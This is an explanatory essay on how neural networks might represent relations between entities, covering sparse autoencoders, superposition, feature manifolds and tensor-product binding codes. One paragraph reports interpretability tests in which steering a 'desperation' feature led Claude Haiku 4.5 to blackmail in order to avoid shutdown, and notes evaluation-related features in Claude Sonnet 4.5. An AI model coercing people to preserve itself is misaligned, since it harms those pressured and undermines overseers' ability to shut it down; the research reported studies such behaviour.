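# How neural networks represent relations between entities, and whether lists of features can describe it

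## Features, relations and the binding problem

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which researchers treat as a vector because it specifies a point in space. Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out what these vectors represent. Much of it describes an activation as a set of features, which are properties that the vector represents as present to some degree, such as "mentions a cat" or "is in French".

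A set of features for individual entities and actions leaves out how the entities are related. Someone who reads "cats chase dogs" learns which animals do the chasing, but features for cats, dogs and chasing don't specify this. Researchers disagree about how neural networks represent this information, and about whether a list of features can describe it.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

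Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "cats chase dogs" can be split into three tokens. The transformer then uses a lookup table to give each token a starting vector, called its embedding. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

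Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back on. The running total at a token is its residual stream, so the activation at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added:

activation after layer *n* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

What one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

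A layer consists of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the head adds the second token's value, scaled by that weight, to the first token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that which token a head draws from is separable from what it moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that might specialise in fetching adjectives.

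In GPT-type models, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "cats chase dogs", the vector at "dogs" can include information from "cats" and "chase", but the vector at "cats" does not depend on the words after it. By the middle layers, the vector at "dogs" may therefore represent more than dogs. A relation between two words could be represented in one vector or across several, so an experimenter who examines only one token may miss it.

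### Feature directions and the tools for finding them

Early researchers hoped that each neuron, a single number in an activation, would represent one concept. Some neurons do, but many respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this as a main reason the field moved from neurons to other units. The most common is the feature direction, a direction in activation space along which the network writes a feature. The activation's projection onto that direction (a dot product) measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the whole activation is a weighted sum of such directions.

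A linear probe finds a direction for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. For example, the researcher collects activations from sentences that mention cats and from sentences that don't, then fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. A more powerful classifier may succeed only because it has learned the task itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes control tasks as the standard guard against this. The researcher measures how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity, for instance by training the same probe on arbitrary labels.

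Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without a chosen property. An SAE is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction in a learned dictionary, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its entry. In the standard version, training minimises

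(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the active entries)

where a larger λ forces the network to use fewer or weaker entries. Other versions simply fix how many entries may be active, and Barez and colleagues report that common settings run from 32 to 150. A person or a program then examines the texts that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a label. An SAE can describe an activation only as a sum of items from a dictionary, so it builds in the feature account to some extent, and its output cannot by itself show that this account is the right one.

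Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher runs a model on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it at the matching point of a run on another input, leaving the rest alone. Suppose a model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar". If replacing the vector for Miles Davis with the vector for Cat Stevens changes the answer to "guitar", that vector affects the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) ran a variant of this test in which they calculated the replacement vector instead of copying it. One weakness of patching, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, is that the result can depend on how the experimenter alters the input and which score is used to measure the effect.

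### Predicates with one place and with two

Logic has terms for what a list of features may lack. A predicate is a sentence with gaps where names can go. "*x* is a cat" and "*x* is hot" are one-place, or monadic, predicates. Each has one gap, and filling it with a name gives a sentence that is true or false of a single thing. "*x* chases *y*" has two gaps and holds of a pair of things in a certain order. That cats chase dogs does not entail that dogs chase cats. Some two-place predicates, such as "*x* is next to *y*", are symmetric, so the order makes no difference. "*x* gives *y* to *z*" has three places.

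The features that researchers usually report are monadic. "Mentions chasing" is a property of a piece of text, even though chasing is a relation, and a network could mark it as present without recording who chases whom. The difficulty arises even when joining a subject to a one-place predicate. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that SAEs suit concepts better than propositions. A dictionary may well have entries for *Australia* and *hot*, but it could not have one for every proposition, so the two entries must somehow combine into *Australia is hot*. In a text about a hot day in Australia and a cold one in Norway, all four concepts are active, and the list does not show which temperature goes with which country.

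Relations also differ in where the model gets them. "The captain helped the baker" states a contextual relation. Nothing in the training data determines whether this captain helped this baker or the reverse, so the model has to construct the relation while it processes the prompt. A stored relation is one the model learned in training and holds in its weights, such as the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. A model can therefore complete "Miles Davis plays the" correctly although the prompt never mentions a trumpet. Researchers often write stored relations as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (*Miles Davis*, *plays the instrument*, *trumpet*). Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 such relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, including everyday knowledge (bananas are yellow), linguistic knowledge and facts about famous people.

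An experiment can confuse the two kinds of relation. English text presumably has many more dogs chasing cats than cats chasing dogs, so a model that had lost the word order of "dogs chase cats" could still guess the chaser from what it learned in training. It would then get "cats chase dogs" wrong. Tests of contextual relations therefore need to include both orders, or use nouns like "captain" and "baker", for which neither order is much more likely.

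### The binding problem

Suppose that a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector for each word. With three made-up vectors,

cats = (1, 0, 2)  chase = (0, 3, 1)  dogs = (2, 1, 0)

the running example comes out as

cats + chase + dogs = (3, 4, 3)

dogs + chase + cats = (3, 4, 3)

The two sentences get the same vector because addition ignores order, so no decoder could tell them apart. Longer vectors would not help, because the two sums would still be equal in every dimension.

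If the subject always counts double, "cats chase dogs" becomes (4, 4, 5) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 5, 3), so the two sentences no longer have the same sum. But the feature account already uses weights to show how strongly a feature is present, so a text that dwelt on cats would look like one in which cats do the chasing.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the same sentence and lists parallel cases from other fields: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols, as do "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) contrasts a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck. In each case the network needs to record which items belong together, or which item fills which position. Making that record is called binding, and the binding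 problem is the question of how a network can do it.

The binding problem is older than language models. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961 and follows it through later debates in neuroscience about how the brain joins a colour to the right shape. If separate groups of units stand for colours and for fruits, a red apple beside a green pear activates the same units as a green apple beside a red pear. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) finds the same problem in the connectionist literature of 1987, in a network with one group of neurons for a point's *x* coordinate and another for its *y* coordinate. This works for one point, but with two points, four coordinates are active and the network doesn't represent which *x* belongs with which *y*.

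In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing directed relations of this kind. Wattenberg and Viégas recount that many of the replies proposed binding mechanisms. In 2020 Greff and colleagues still held that existing networks could not bind information flexibly, and they blamed this for the networks' poor generalisation. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, start from the observation that networks now do very well at language, mathematics and programming, where order and position decide the meaning. Such networks must therefore have some way of keeping track of both, but how they bind this information remains an open question.

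The word-sum code is a deliberately poor model of a transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each token and also receives information about word position. But the same collision can occur in a transformer. Suppose an attention head at the full stop after "cats chase dogs" attends equally to the three words. It adds up their values, and if those values reflect only the identity of the words, the result is the same for "dogs chase cats". Word position can help the network tell the two sentences apart, but it does not by itself determine who chases whom. In "It is dogs that cats chase", the dogs come first but the cats are the chasers.

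### Readable, used, and stored in a format

When a researcher reports that a model "represents" cats as the chasers, this may mean that an outside decoder can recover the fact from the activations, that the model's own behaviour depends on it, or that the network stores it in a particular format. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

A successful probe is evidence that the information is readable, but the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to locate whatever object the robot is targeting. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may have learned only to locate the red mug. Similarly, a probe meant to identify the subject of "cats chase dogs" could have learned to report the first noun instead.

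A model may also make no use of information that a probe can read from its internal states. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though nobody uses that information to navigate. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of how much the model relied on the property.

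To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and observe the output. McCoy and colleagues took a model's encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited it so that "clever" moved from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret because later parts of a network can partly compensate when a researcher disables an attention head, as Hu and colleagues point out. Even when an edit has an effect, the result may fit more than one account of what the edited part does.

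The feature account and its relational rivals disagree about format. Pairs of the letters A, B and C, for example, could be encoded in two ways. One code numbers the letters 1 to 3 and lists them in order, so that CA becomes (3, 1). The other gives each of the nine possible pairs its own arbitrary vector, with all nine linearly independent. A linear probe for the first letter can succeed on either code, and replacing the whole vector for CA with the vector for AB would change the behaviour of a network that used either. The results differ when a probe is fitted to eight pairs and tested on the ninth. If AC is withheld, the probe can still read its first letter correctly from the first code, but in the second code the vector for AC is unrelated to the other eight. Evidence about format therefore has to come from tests where the candidate formats would give different results, and high decoding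 or patching scores cannot replace such tests.

Researchers have proposed several accounts of binding. The feature account treats an activation as a set of features, each with its own direction, and can include "cats as the chaser" as another feature. Role–filler codes, which McCoy and colleagues defend, have one vector for each element (the filler) and one for each position (the role), and bind the two by a form of multiplication called the tensor product. Accounts based on links across tokens keep the words in separate vectors and connect them by reference. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the mechanism they rely on, in which later attention heads recover information written at an earlier token. A fourth account, which Hernandez and colleagues studied for stored relations, uses maps between entity vectors. It treats a relation such as *plays the instrument*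 as a fixed transformation that takes the vector for Miles Davis to the vector for "trumpet".

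## The case for describing activations as sets of features

The feature account rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which has this form for an activation *x*:

*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is a feature direction, and each *a* is the strength of that feature at the token. Researchers call features sparse because nearly all of these strengths are zero for any given token. The number of features, *n*, can be much larger than the number of dimensions in *x*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis in this form and uses the term superposition for having more features than dimensions.

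Elhage and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that most of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices and adding up the results, so a later layer can read a direction in a single step. They suspect that other formats, though possible, are generally inefficient. They also point to older findings about word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis allows for complex features. Detecting sarcasm, for example, may take many layers of non-linear computation, as long as the network then represents the result as a direction.

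### How more features than dimensions can fit

If all directions have length 1, the inner product of the activation with the direction of feature *j* is

*v*ⱼ · *x* = *a*ⱼ + (the sum, over every other feature *i*, of *a*ᵢ × (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ))

The first term is the strength of the feature, and the rest is interference from other features. Interference disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, though it has room for far more that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.16, so a later layer can still distinguish a feature at strength 1 from one at 0. If 100,000 were active, the interference would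 be about 5, and the layer could no longer tell the two apart, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such a code. They built small networks that compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list, using a final step (a ReLU) that replaces negative values with zero. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

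Some networks placed two features in exactly opposite directions, so that one pushes a number up and the other pushes it down. The ReLU lets the network read each separately. This fails only when both are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is independently active on 1% of inputs. However, the experimenters chose the features, and they caution that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

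### What sparse autoencoders found in 2023 and 2024

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so researchers turned to SAEs to find them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron in a small language model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They wanted features whose activity a person could describe, whose effects on later computation matched the description, and which together accounted for much of what the layer does. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, but took no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient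 description. Lewis Smith disputes the first view in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method works beyond tiny models by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

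Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model produce an error message. Forcing it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the corrected code would have given. Both changes are what we would expect if the feature represents errors in code.

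The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Chris Olah suggests in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that most features may be too rare for current methods to find. Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own feature may still be present as a combination of other features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But the binding problem arises again if the text also mentions a city in another state.

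### Reading and steering models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies tested more carefully what individual features do. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a model's weights to predict which output token a feature should promote. They then set the feature to zero and measured the change in that token's logit, the score the model turns into a probability. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of associated tokens. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. However, only about a quarter of features in the Gemma models met the criteria for a coherent set of tokens. That share depends on the thresholds chosen,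 but it suggests that many features need another kind of description.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature. SAEs had performed poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports much better results after choosing the features with labelled datasets instead of descriptions written by a language model, so part of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features. Asking the model to include a concept in its answers still worked somewhat better than steering with SAEs.

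In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner show why the choice of feature matters. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features for green that were active on the same token and had similar descriptions. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature fed into later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the hex value of green.

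The researchers then tested whether a language model could pick the effective feature from groups of three to five lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most, which is how features are usually labelled. It scored 0.355 when also given information about the feature's downstream connections and the output tokens it promotes. In this test of only ten groups, the usual labelling method was therefore barely better than chance at telling the lookalikes apart.

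Researchers also use features to examine models before release. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that features related to evaluations became active more often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through post-training, and they steered the model along those features. Goel and colleagues strengthened several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 during a test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses to blackmail, but strengthening one of the features made it do so. Strengthening the others had no effect.

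These results support the claim that many directions are meaningful and that models use them, but they don't establish that an SAE has found the one correct list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an SAE supplies one set of sparse coordinates that reconstructs the activations well, and that other sets might do equally well. They add that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure. Researchers can trace how features affect one another on a particular prompt, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. But Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference as a central obstacle to extending such explanations to the model in general.

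### How a feature account can handle relations

A defender of the feature account can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" by using role-specific features. The activation for the first sentence would contain *cats as chaser*, *chasing* and *dogs as chased*, while the activation for the second would contain *dogs as chaser*, *chasing* and *cats as chased*. The two lists differ, so the sentences no longer collide as they did in the word-sum code. Each feature is still monadic, because "mentions cats as the chaser" is a property of one piece of text.

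Researchers have found features that behave somewhat like this. In work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a circle in the code for a drawing activated "eye" features only when it was part of a larger structure that activated "face" features, so the same shape can have different features depending on its role in the drawing. One drawback is that the number of features grows with the number of roles. An SAE could also return several directions for the same concept, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features.

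Role-specific features can't distinguish every pair of sentences. For example, "cats chase mice and wolves chase dogs" and "cats chase dogs and wolves chase mice" both give a list with cats and wolves as chasers and mice and dogs as chased. To separate the two, a single vector would need more specific features, such as *cats as chaser of mice*, or some way to mark which chaser goes with which chased animal.

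A transformer can avoid this problem by keeping the animals on different tokens and relating them through attention. The queries and keys that an attention head compares are linear functions of the activations (apart from a normalisation step). If the activations are sums of features, the match between tokens *s* and *t* is also a sum:

match(*s*, *t*) = sum over all pairs of features *i*, *j* of *a*ᵢ(*s*) × *a*ⱼ(*t*) × *M*ᵢⱼ

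Here *M*ᵢⱼ is a fixed number, set by the head's weights, that measures how well feature *i* in the query matches feature *j* in the key. A head at "dogs" could use a large value of *M* to find the verb whose object is "dogs" and move information about that verb to "dogs". Liu and Deng calculate how much each feature direction contributes to the next layer's queries and keys, and find that features contribute most strongly to attention in the middle layers.

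This makes good use of the architecture and keeps the features at each token monadic. But a full description of the sentence now has to include the features, which token each one is on, and which tokens attention connects, and "token *s* attends to token *t*" is a two-place relation. A defender can accept this and treat the feature account as a theory of what each vector contains, while the rest of the network handles relations.

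The network could also have a feature for a relational situation as a whole. Templeton and colleagues found such a feature for addition in code. It was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add numbers, but not when the code defined it to multiply. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that added. For the feature to be active in the right cases, the model must have computed how the functions were related, but the feature represents a single property, that the function performs addition. When the researchers forced the feature on in code with no addition, the model behaved as if the code had specified addition.

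Whether an answer is correct also depends on its relation to the question. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The most active features in the averaged activation concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, while an ordinary SAE mostly returned features for digits and arithmetic. Averaging discards token order, as the word-sum code does, so the information about the mistake must have been in individual vectors before averaging.

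Features for whole situations work best for situations that recur. Addition and wrong answers are common enough in training for a network to learn a direction for each. A network is much less likely to have a separate direction for "the captain helped the baker" and for every other sentence of that form, so new combinations need one of the other solutions.

### Features with more than one dimension

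The original formula gives each feature a single direction, which doesn't suit some concepts well. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such structure by grouping similar SAE directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that days and months lie on circles, in the correct order.

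A circle needs two dimensions, but any two ordinary features also span two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and separate directions for different breeds of dog an example of parts that don't occur together. A circle of days resists both kinds of splitting. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum but lets each term have several dimensions:

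*x* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + …

where *f*ᵢ is now a short vector, such as a position on a circle, and the matrix *V*ᵢ places it in activation space. The models also use the circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers intervened on them during problems such as finding the day four days after Friday, and moving the activation along the circle changed the answer predictably.

How much of the original account still holds depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's 2024 updates, Olah separates the claim that features have one dimension from the claim that they combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. He considers the second claim much more important. Researchers could adapt most existing methods to features with several dimensions, but if features didn't add and scale, they would have to go "back to the drawing board". When the days of the week are represented as points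 on a circle, each day still has its own direction, so a probe for Tuesday works as before.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise this hypothesis to manifolds, which are curves and curved surfaces. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They found curved structures for age, temperature, colour and days in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

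An SAE could capture a manifold with a small, fixed group of directions that are all active together, or it could tile the manifold, with different features active on different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, with each manifold spread over many partly redundant features. On the manifold for calendar years, for example, some features were active on every tenth year and others tracked the decade. They argue that this explains several earlier disappointing results with SAEs. If a feature covers only one patch of a curved surface, strengthening it pushes the activation off the surface, so steering is unreliable even though the model represents the concept.

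*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) objects that the training objective of a standard SAE treats each token independently and assumes that about the same number of features are active throughout a text. In the models studied, preceding tokens accounted for up to about 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations became more complex as the text went on. The paper proposes a method that splits each activation into a part that is predictable from context and a sparse part that is new. This method correctly parsed garden path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure, while existing SAEs had significant trouble with them.

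These amendments make the feature account more flexible, but a feature with several dimensions can still be a one-place property. "The day is Wednesday" holds of one thing, whether the network represents it with a direction or a point on a circle. If a network represented "the meeting moved from Tuesday to Friday" by adding the points for both days on the same circle, "from Friday to Tuesday" would give the same sum. The formula of Bhalla and colleagues allows only one point per manifold, so a vector that represents both days again needs role-specific features, with one circle for the old day and another for the new day.

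Engels and colleagues define a feature as any function from some set of inputs to a vector, so a single feature could represent the ordered pair (Tuesday, Friday). If its value simply listed the two days side by side, and the days varied independently, their test would split it into one feature for the old day and one for the new day. If the network combined the days in some other way, the pair might count as one irreducible feature, but that label would not explain how the network built it from Tuesday, Friday and their roles.

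## How one vector can hold roles and their fillers

Role–filler codes distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" by binding each word (the filler) to its role in the sentence. In the first sentence, *cats* fills the agent role (the chaser) and *dogs* the patient role (the one being chased).

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed the code on which most later work builds, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on neural networks. He first rewrites a structure as an unordered set of filler–role pairs. The string *aba*, for example, becomes *a* in first position, *b* in second position and *a* in third position. Because the roles record the order of the letters, the pairs can be combined by addition without losing that order, provided that each pair has a suitable vector of its own.

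### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky obtains that vector by multiplication. The tensor product of a filler vector *f* and a role vector *r*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, contains every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. For two vectors this is the same as the outer product, a table with one row for each number in *f* and one column for each number in *r*. The tensor product representation (TPR) of a structure is the sum of these tables:

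TPR = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ

Take some short vectors for the running example:

cats = (1, 0)  dogs = (0, 1)  agent = (1, 1)  patient = (1, −1)

With each inner bracket standing for one row of the table, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ agent + dogs ⊗ patient = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, −1]] = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

dogs ⊗ agent + cats ⊗ patient = [[0, 0], [1, 1]] + [[1, −1], [0, 0]] = [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

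The two sentences now have different codes, although both use the same four vectors. A complete code would also include *chase* in the role of verb, but that would require longer role vectors.

Recovering a filler from the table is called unbinding. Each role *j* needs an unbinding vector *u*ⱼ with this property:

*r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ = 1 if *i* = *j*, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the TPR by *u*ⱼ then removes every pair except the one wanted:

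TPR × *u*ⱼ = *f*₁(*r*₁ · *u*ⱼ) + *f*₂(*r*₂ · *u*ⱼ) + … = *f*ⱼ

In the example, the unbinding vector for the agent is (½, ½), because its inner product is 1 with (1, 1) and 0 with (1, −1). Multiplying the table for "cats chase dogs" by (½, ½) gives (1, 0), which is *cats*. The unbinding vector for the patient is (½, −½), and multiplying the table by it gives (0, 1), which is *dogs*.

Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The example has no room for the verb because two dimensions allow only two linearly independent roles. The procedure can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying the table for "cats chase dogs" by *cats* from the left gives (1, 1), the agent vector. For "cats chase cats" it gives (2, 0), the sum of agent and patient, because *cats* fills both roles.

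A network can also change the structure without first taking it apart. Multiplying either table on the right by [[1, 0], [0, −1]] swaps agent and patient, turning "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". The same matrix would work for any two animals. Smolensky shows that some standard operations on data structures are also linear, including removing the first item of a list and extracting the left or right branch of a tree.

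The simplest role vectors contain a single 1, such as (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient. The first column of the table then holds the agent and the second holds the patient. Many early networks used this kind of layout. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky treats these designs as special cases of the TPR. With role vectors like (1, 1) and (1, −1), both roles use every column, so an experimenter would not find the agent in either column alone. This makes little difference in a purely linear network, because a change of coordinates turns one code into the other.

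### Codes that need less space

A TPR is larger than the vectors it combines. Filler vectors with 1,000 numbers and role vectors with 10 give a table of 10,000 numbers, while a language model's activations have a fixed length. Several other codes keep the result as short as the original vectors.

The simplest is additive matrix binding, which Wattenberg and Viégas trace through several earlier proposals. It represents the ordered pair (*x*, *y*) as

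*r* = *Ax* + *By*

where *A* and *B* are two different fixed matrices. Suppose that *A* leaves a vector unchanged and *B* reverses the sign of its second number. "Cats chase dogs" is then (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1), and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). With long vectors and random rotations for *A* and *B*, a feature direction *v* in the agent's vector becomes *Av*, which is almost perpendicular to *Bv*. The inner product of *r* with *Av* therefore measures approximately how strongly the agent has the feature. But the vector now holds two sets of features, so there is more interference than in the code for one animal.

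Attention heads could write a similar sum. Suppose that, at the full stop after "cats chase dogs", one head attends to the subject and another to the object. Each head multiplies what it reads by its own fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, which then contains *Ax* + *By* along with its earlier contents. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because a single head's matrix usually preserves only some of the information the head reads, different heads' matrices may not be far enough apart, and the network also applies non-linear steps. *A* and *B* also don't explain how the heads find the subject and object.

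Another approach is to compute the table and compress it. Plate, in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, does this with circular convolution, which adds up the table's entries along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. Two vectors of *n* numbers then produce a third vector of *n* numbers. For a table with two rows and two columns, the first number of the result is the top-left entry plus the bottom-right entry, and the second is the sum of the other two:

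cats chase dogs: [[1, 1], [1, −1]] → (0, 2)

dogs chase cats: [[1, −1], [1, 1]] → (2, 0)

cats chase cats: [[2, 0], [0, 0]] → (2, 0)

The compressed code differs between the first two sentences but is the same for the last two, even though their tables differ. Long, random vectors make such collisions unlikely, but the recovered filler is still only approximately right. Plate therefore adds a separate memory that can replace the noisy filler with a clean version.

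The fixed length makes nesting easier. In "wolves know that cats chase dogs", what the wolves know is itself a structure. With the basic TPR, binding the table for "cats chase dogs" to another role produces a larger, three-dimensional table. With circular convolution, the code for the inner sentence is an ordinary vector that can fill a role in the outer one. In *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1993) uses such codes for nested relations and estimates how similar two structures are from the inner product of their codes. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an additive version of nesting, in which each node of a tree is *M*₁ times its left branch plus *M*₂ times its right branch. The order in which the matrices multiply a word then depends on where the word is in the tree.

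Researchers call this family of compressed codes vector symbolic architectures. Some of them use vectors of zeros and ones. In one such scheme, the network combines two vectors by shuffling the second in a fixed way and adding it to the first, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Either vector can then be recovered exactly from the sum and the other vector, but Wattenberg and Viégas note that effective storage requires extremely long vectors.

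### One formula for the whole family

McCoy and colleagues bring these codes under one formula by allowing a linear transformation after the TPR:

activation = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + … + *f*ₙ ⊗ *r*ₙ) + *b*

Here the matrix *W* turns the table into a vector of the required length, and *b* is a constant vector. Without this step, the number of activations would have to equal the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector. If a network had 127 activations, a prime number, one of the two vectors would need to have length 1. Another reason for the step is that networks may store the same structure in different coordinates, which McCoy and colleagues compare to measuring height in feet or metres. For their purposes, a network that used a TPR but rotated, stretched or reordered its numbers would still encode fillers and roles in the same way.

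Circular convolution fits the formula because it only adds up entries of the table, which a matrix *W* can do. Another code, Multiply-Add-Permute, binds two vectors by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, which keeps only the table's diagonal. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR, given suitable fillers, roles and *W*.

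Additive matrix binding fits as well. With the agent vector held constant, *W*(*f* ⊗ agent) is a linear function of the filler, so some matrix *A* gives the same result:

*W*(*f* ⊗ agent) = *Af*  *W*(*f* ⊗ patient) = *Bf*

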